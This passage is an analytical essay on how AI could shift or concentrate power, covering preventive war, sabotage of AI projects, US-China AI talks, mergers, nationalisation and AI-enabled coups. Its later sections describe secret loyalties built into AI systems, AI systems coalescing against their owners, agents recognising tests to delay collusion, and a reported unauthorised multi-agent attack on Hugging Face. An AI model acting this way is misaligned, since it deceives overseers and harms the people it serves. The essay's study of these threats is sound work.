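Much depends on whether the follower can detect the leader's advances. It would notice new missile defences or large numbers of sensors in the ocean, but it might not notice if the leader found a better way to analyse its existing satellite images. Even then, the leader's president would have to trust that an untested system had found every weapon, and risk the country's survival on it. A window of advantage is therefore more likely to frighten the follower than to tempt the leader into a nuclear strike,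 though a frightened follower could also start a war.

### Why level rivals might still fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so rivals could in principle always do better by agreeing on a division that reflects their strength. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why they sometimes fight instead. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 40 from war (half of 100, minus 10), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40.

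Two near-equal states may fail to reach a settlement because each misjudges the other's strength. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, and each expects to lose 10 by fighting. If one puts its chance of winning at 70% and the other puts its own at 60%, they expect 60 and 50 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. AI probably makes this mistake easier to make, because governments can keep their best systems secret and nobody has tried those systems in a war between great powers.

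They may also fail because power is about to shift. The rising state can promise to keep sharing equally once it is stronger, but by then it will have no reason to keep the promise. Let *p* be its chance of winning a war now and *q* its chance later. Count this year's share of what is in dispute as 1 and all later years together as *F*, and let *c* be what a war costs the declining state. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

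(1 − p)(1 + F) − c.

If it waits, the rising state can at best give it everything this year, and after that only a share that matches its reduced strength:

1 + (1 − q)F.

Fighting now is better for the declining state if

F(q − p) > p + c.

The table gives the highest cost at which a preventive war would still pay, if *F* is 20.

| Rising state's chance of winning now | Its chance later | War pays if it costs less than |
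|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Never pays |
| 50% | 50% | Never pays |
| 50% | 60% | 1.5 years' worth of the stakes |
| 80% | 90% | 1.2 years' worth |
| 50% | 90% | 7.5 years' worth |

A very unequal pair of states can be stable if neither expects the balance of power to change. Equally powerful states are in danger of war if both expect one to pull ahead, and their equality makes a preventive war more attractive because the declining state still has a good chance of winning it. A small gap today therefore keeps the peace only if states also expect it to stay small, or consider war too damaging in any case.

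Two states with equal AI capabilities could easily expect one to pull ahead. As calculated earlier, a follower that stays seven months behind falls further behind in capability if progress speeds up, and a self-reinforcing economic lead would also widen the gap. Promises offer little protection, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They add that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

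Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect restraint. In the example, a state level with its rival would not attack if the damage it suffered from war exceeded 9.5 years' worth of the stakes, even if it was certain to lose a later war. Most people would judge the damage from a nuclear war to be greater than that. But a state that also expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack while it still has one.

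History gives some support to both sides. In 1914, some German leaders wanted war before Russia finished strengthening its army, although historians disagree about how much this mattered. After 1945, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not want another war and did not think the public would tolerate such an attack.

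Uncertainty about who will win the AI race may also help prevent war. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up has no reason to start a preventive war, but it has less reason to accept an agreement that would keep it in second place.

### The threat of sabotage

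A state loses far less by sabotage than by war, so it might use sabotage to prevent even a small shift in power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligent AI, because the AI would endanger it whether or not the rival kept control. Any state that bids for dominance must therefore expect others to disable its project. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it is already the default.

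They expect states to climb a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spying on developers' staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model turns out worse.
3. Open cyber attacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missile strikes on data centres.
5. Threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think burying the data centres would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to tell one another what would provoke each step of escalation, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They model the agreement not to fortify on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences.

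Detection may be the weakest part of the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line against a rival letting a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that states would approach this line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's research has risen, but it is hard to name the month in which a worried government should have acted. A model that programs better is also better at AI research, so a spy could not easily tell a dangerous project from an ordinary product. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal underestimates this difficulty.

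Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyber attack would provoke nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everybody would notice if the grid failed, whereas a company could automate its research without any outward sign. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's better reply is that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice.

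Knowing who sabotaged an AI project matters less for stopping the project than for what happens next. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that sabotage, unlike a nuclear attack, doesn't give the victim a clear line to respond to. He and Oscar Delaney also doubt that victims could tell who had sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a ruined training run stays ruined whoever did it. That is true, but training runs also fail because of ordinary bugs, and a government might mistake a bug for an attack or blame the wrong country. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns that hard-to-trace attacks make escalation between great powers more likely.

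*The ability to strike* a project and stop it for good is doubtful. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them.

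Between near-equal states, sabotage that only delays a project may be enough to deter. If the leader is seven months ahead and sabotage sets it back seven months, the two are level again. The leader can also sabotage the follower, and may be better at it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. A growing lead in AI could take both abilities away from the follower. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

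Deterrence requires restraint from both the victim and the saboteur. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, a project costs 5, and sabotage has a 90% chance of ruining it. Going ahead is still worth 5 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. To deter the state, its rivals would have to add a punishment worth at least 5.6 whenever sabotage succeeds, and punishment invites retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the state spend money on protection and choose less risky methods, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

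A state also has little reason to stop if its rivals will sabotage it anyway. Each state gains from slowing the others while its own project continues, so a victim could reasonably see any attack as a bid for dominance. The problem is again that states cannot make binding promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could share off-switches, and that AI systems could inspect a data centre and report only whether it complies, though they call the inspection idea speculative.

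Threats of sabotage would probably slow a leader down, but they seem too unreliable to keep power divided for long. Even Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to gain some years until states can verify an agreement. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could check compliance with that limit much more easily, but everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

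### Two AI powers or more

By most measures, only the United States and China are AI powers. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the world of AI bipolar and counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. He thinks middle powers may never catch up if frontier models keep needing more chips, energy and money, and if AI speeds up its own development.

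Chatham House considers a multipolar market possible. It expects defence spending and the wish for independence to help smaller countries, and a fall in AI investment could shift attention from frontier models to cheaper ones. Venture investment in European AI with both military and civilian uses grew by about 80% between 2024 and 2025. Israel's AI industry ranks seventh in the world by some measures, though its economy ranks 29th. But Chatham House deliberately leaves AGI out of its analysis. The analysis does not really contradict Segal, because many countries could have useful military AI while only two could build the best models.

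A coalition might do better than any middle power alone, because its members could share the fixed cost of training. Abecassis and colleagues, who propose such a project, note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They expect a leading training run in 2028 to cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it to cost $20.6 billion. The European Union's members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, so they could afford such a project.

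These cost estimates are probably too low, because a developer also has to pay for experiments, staff and serving customers. Anthropic's purchase commitments come to about $895 billion. The EU plans five large computing sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together they would give it roughly half of what the United States had in October 2025. By the earlier estimates of how fast training becomes cheaper, a coalition with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be seven to 15 months behind. Its members might then be able to do without American or Chinese models for most purposes, but they would first have to agree on how to share the costs and make decisions.

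Two other middle powers, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could hurt either AI power by withholding chipmaking machines or chips. They can use this leverage more easily alongside the United States than against it, because the Dutch firm ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts and Taiwan depends on American military support. Countries that only host data centres have less leverage. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted US-based companies.

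Some states can refuse demands without having frontier AI. France, India and Russia have nuclear weapons, and as long as those weapons would survive a first strike, even a much stronger AI power would have to respect these countries' most important interests. AI companies have no such protection from their own governments.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the talks a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao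 (2026) finds this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI again. At their September meeting in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups.

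An alert channel could prevent some of the misunderstandings that make sabotage dangerous. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American AI agent breached a Chinese ministry's systems, a quick message might persuade China that it was an accident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

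The next exchange was due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November for about an hour. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have announced a formal round of the dialogue either.

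Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that this does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. But Xi did say that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such a rule would reduce the risk of an accidental war if both armed forces followed it, but neither could easily check that the other did.

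The two countries have gone on competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. None of the agreements limits how fast either side develops AI or lets it inspect the other's projects, so they do little to ease the fear that one side will pull ahead. McGuire suspects that the two countries can achieve little beyond the September results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

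## How several powers could become one without a large capability gap

Deterrence may keep states from attacking one another, but power can become concentrated without an attack, even when rival AI systems are equally good. Competitors can merge or run out of money. A government can take over its country's developers, or a small group can take over the government. The powers that remain can also agree to form a single authority.

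### Mergers and exits

Near-identical models reduce profits, so a close race may end with a developer going bankrupt. Each exit raises the profits of those that remain. In the standard economic model used earlier, with total sales of $100 billion, five companies each earn $4 billion before fixed costs, four each earn $6.25 billion and two each earn $25 billion. A market that can't support five developers might therefore settle at three or four. It is most likely to shrink to one if the last two sell almost the same product and compete on price.

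SpaceX's deals in 2026 create another kind of concentration, in which one owner gains more of the products and assets around its AI models. SpaceX already owned xAI when it bought the maker of Cursor. Barbarino (2026) reports in *SpaceX, Tesla Eye December Merger Deal, And More Rumors* that SpaceX and Tesla have since formed committees to review a merger, which they could announce as early as December. The merger would add Tesla's factories and robots but leave the number of frontier developers unchanged.

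It would be hard for one leading developer to buy another now. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at $1.3 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion counting shares promised to employees, so a buyer would probably have to pay mostly in its own shares. A fall in AI share prices would make a purchase cheaper and leave weaker developers looking for a buyer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observed in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that investors were still nervous after Anthropic's record sale.

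### What merger law can stop

American law would probably stop two healthy leading developers from merging. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. In the third quarter of 2026, a federal court used it to stop Henkel, which makes Loctite glue, from buying the maker of Loctite's main competitor, Liquid Nails, for $725 million. According to The Legal 500's *Global M&A Trends* (2026), the court accepted a narrow definition of the market as construction adhesives sold in shops, and the merged company would have had over 80% of that market. The court relied heavily on internal documents in which each company named the other as its chief rival. Leading AI developers presumably have similar documents.

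The definition of the market could decide an AI case too. Under the American guidelines of 2023, the authorities presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) and either lifts it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' shares. In the earlier figures for companies' use of models through paid interfaces, Anthropic has 32% and OpenAI 25%, so their merger would add

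2 × 32 × 25 = 1,600

points and would clearly be presumed harmful. In the broader count of model use, the index is about 1,150 and the largest developer has 19%. If it bought a developer with 10%, the index would rise by 380 to 1,530 and the merged company would have 29%, which is just inside both limits.

Antitrust authorities also have to be willing to try to block a merger. Paramount completed its $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026, after the Justice Department declined to challenge it (Skadden, *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda*, 2026). Twelve states sued but settled for promises about the merged company's conduct, including 30 cinema releases a year. Two merging AI developers might similarly promise to keep selling both families of models, but one board would still decide what to train next.

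A company in financial trouble has more ways to combine with a competitor. American law can allow an otherwise illegal merger if the company for sale is about to fail and has no buyer that would harm competition less. A competitor can also hire the company's staff and license its technology, as Microsoft did with the AI developer Inflection in 2024. Britain's competition authority treated that arrangement as a merger but approved it.

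Merger law can't stop a company from becoming a monopoly when its competitors give up. Courts can act against a monopolist that breaks the law, but they have recently been reluctant to break one up. A federal judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of online advertising. In September 2026 she refused to make it sell its advertising exchange and instead ordered changes in its conduct and six years of oversight, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Over a gap of 17 months like that one, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double about four times. Competition law is therefore much better at keeping several developers in the market than at bringing competitors back once one company has a monopoly.

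Developers could also give up some of their independence without merging. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. The administration suspected that they wanted to protect their position. An agreement on pace alone would leave them competing for customers, but one that also covered prices or access would make them act more like a single company.

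### When a government takes over its developers

A government might nationalise its AI developers because it fears a rival state's programme, or because an accident convinces it that companies can't keep AI under control. It would first need legal authority, and would then have to bring the chips, models and enough of the staff into one project and decide who else may use the results.

A government takeover of AI companies would be legally difficult in the United States. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Even with Congress's approval, the government would have to compensate the owners, and Anthropic alone is worth more than a year of American defence spending. Researchers could resign, and foreign customers might switch to a supplier that no government ran. A takeover could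 also be temporary. The American government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920.

Governments can gain much of the control over AI developers without owning them. In June 2026, the United States decided for about two weeks who could use Anthropic's best models. Hashim and colleagues report that California has since proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Under rules like these, developers would remain separate from one another but would be less independent of the government.

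Nationalisation could also open a gap between countries that were level before. Suppose a country merges five developers with equal computing power, each level with a foreign competitor. The competitor now has a fifth of the merged project's computing power. By the earlier estimates of how fast the computing power needed for training falls, this would put it 5 to 11 months behind. That assumes the project would use all its chips as effectively as the separate companies had, which it probably couldn't, because some of those chips serve customers and the five research teams would duplicate some work. The other country could merge its own developers in response.

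Power would then still be divided between the two states, but whoever controlled a country's one project would control all of its best AI.

### Seizing a government with AI

A coup normally needs the help of many people, who may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy, because a few people could use AI to do the work that soldiers and officials do now.

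They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into their systems, so that military robots would pass every test and then help with a coup after the army deployed them. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the best AI to themselves and use its abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power step by step.

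All of these plans have weak points. The first two work only after armed forces have handed enough jobs to AI, which could take years. Developers can train models to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, and independent auditors can look for secret loyalties, though they might miss one. Plotters also have to remove the people who could stop the AI and then trust it with the means of taking over. If it isn't fully loyal, it might keep the power for itself.

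In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. This is his answer to Christiano, who accepted that a major state might become able to win a war easily but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo usually assumes that AI systems have already taken over the company.

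If Kokotajlo is right, comparing a company's strength with a state's is misleading, because the company only needs enough influence over the people who command the state's army, not an army that could defeat it. This is plausible in general, since small groups have often gained control of much larger organisations. But lobbying for a favourable law is much easier than winning lasting command of the armed forces, and Kokotajlo doesn't explain how a company would get from one to the other.

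### Whether equally strong developers would prevent it

Competitors are most useful against a coup that starts inside one company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three suppliers each ran a third of an army's autonomous vehicles, a secret loyalty in one company's systems would affect only a third of the vehicles. Legislators and journalists could use other companies' models to examine that company's code or expose its lobbying. A company also can't keep an ability to itself for long if a competitor is only weeks behind.

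Even a lag of a few weeks might be too long. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition, the attacker wins if it needs less time than the follower needs to catch up and then defend itself. Suppose plotters need ten days to take over once they have a new hacking ability. A competitor that gets the same ability on day five, and then needs two weeks to find and close the security holes, would finish on day nineteen, too late to stop them. The competitor could help more if the plotters needed months of visible preparation.

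Having several equally strong developers would give much less protection against a head of government. If five companies all supplied systems that obey the lawful chain of command, the person at the top of that chain would control all of those systems. He could also order a company to stop helping his opponents, and the company would have no police or soldiers to resist with, even if its AI were as good as everyone else's. Protection would have to come from limits on what the systems will do for anyone, and from courts, legislatures and officers that have their own AI. If the government had already merged the developers, there would be no competitor's model to check the government's systems with.

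A coup in one country would not by itself make the world unipolar, because other states could still refuse the new rulers' demands. A coup would be much more dangerous in a country that was already close to dominating the others.

### One world order by treaty

Bostrom thought a world with several AI powers might later unite. *Superintelligence* describes two ways this could happen. A second technological leap could give one power a decisive advantage, which would again require a large gap. Or the powers could unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races, even if they were exactly equal.

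Bostrom (2005) calls the result a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control important matters such as taxes and territory. The definition would cover a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship, and a singleton could leave most decisions to its members.

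A treaty would end the multipolar world only if its members could no longer refuse joint decisions. The United Nations does not meet this condition, because each of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto binding decisions. A treaty that limited the size of training runs wouldn't meet it either. The members would have to give a joint authority so much control over their weapons and data centres that they couldn't leave.

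Bostrom thinks support for such an authority could grow as the dangers of rivalry became clearer, and that a catastrophe could speed this up, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. He also points to the long trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international organisations. In 2005 he thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form by some route. The trend supports this less than it appears to, because nation states have never merged into a world state and many empires have broken up.

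A singleton could also form without a founding treaty if a moral code spread that told its followers to favour one another. Suppose a follower gains an extra *b* whenever it deals with another follower, and following the code costs *c* per dealing. If a share *f* of its partners follow the code, joining pays when

f > c/b.

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 3, the code spreads by itself once 30% follow it, and loses followers below that. But a state that believes it will soon be far ahead may lose more than 10 per dealing by giving up that lead. In that case, it has no reason to join even if everyone else has.

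Powerful states have other reasons to refuse. If one state becomes a tyranny or ruins its economy, its people can move elsewhere and other states can overtake it. As Bostrom acknowledges, those corrections disappear once a single order covers the world, and better surveillance might let a bad order last forever. AI could help inspectors check whether members are obeying a treaty, but the same tools would make the authority enforcing it harder to remove.

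Fast progress would also leave little time to negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the past century's changes happening ten times as fast. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would then all have formed in less than eight months. The essay argues that people can share power by agreement after AGI only if they start working on it beforehand. That seems right, because a state that does not yet know who will lead has more reason to insure itself against losing. The essay also recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chipmaking across democratic countries. That would keep power divided within a coalition without any member having to rely on promises alone.

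### AI systems that cooperate against their owners

All of this assumes that AI systems do what their owners want. In a reply to a reader of his review, Kokotajlo describes a future in which powerful AI systems decide to "join together into a new coalition" and overturn the human order. If the best systems of several companies and states did this, divided ownership would not protect people, because the coalition would control all of those systems.

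For AI systems to combine against their owners, they would need goals that conflicted with their owners' and a way to coordinate, with or without communicating. Each would have to expect that enough others would join. They would also have to agree on what to do afterwards, although their goals might conflict with one another as much as with people's. A single system could ruin the plan by reporting it to its owner.

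Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several AGIs are probably safer for humanity than one. In their thought experiment, each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single AGI probably wouldn't share them, but in a large population about a tenth would, and those AGIs could form a coalition with people, as small states do with larger ones.

The danger is that the other nine-tenths might form a coalition too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's attack model rules out bargaining between AIs, so it can't show whether they would fight one another or divide the world between them. Their thought experiment also assumes that each AGI's values are independent of the others'. If each of five AGIs had a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, the chance that at least one was would be 41%. But developers use similar methods, and some train their models on one another's outputs, so the AGIs may have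 similar values. If all five turned out alike, the chance would be 10%, the same as for a single AGI.

The available evidence covers parts of this scenario separately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, which shows that groups of AI agents can act together without authorisation. But all of those agents belonged to one company, so the attack doesn't show that they would have cooperated with a competitor's agents.

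Pricing software provides some evidence on whether AI systems with different owners would coordinate. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) tested simple learning programs that competed in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Such coordination makes money for the programs' owners at customers' expense, so it doesn't show that AI systems would join forces against their owners. The programs were also far simpler than today's models.

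Antitrust law would be a weak defence even against this milder kind of cooperation. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that two American appeals courts made liability for pricing software depend on whether it pools competitors' private data. If each company's software uses only that company's data, American antitrust law does not apply, even if prices rise together. European authorities can act without proof of a formal agreement, but they must show concerted practices or an exchange of information.

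Testing the full scenario would require agents with different owners and a conflict of interest. For example, testers could put agents from two developers into one simulated company and give them a goal they could reach only by jointly breaking both owners' rules. They could then measure how often one agent reported the other, and whether this happened less often when both ran on the same developer's model. Good behaviour would be only modestly reassuring, because a capable system might recognise the test and wait until later to collude.
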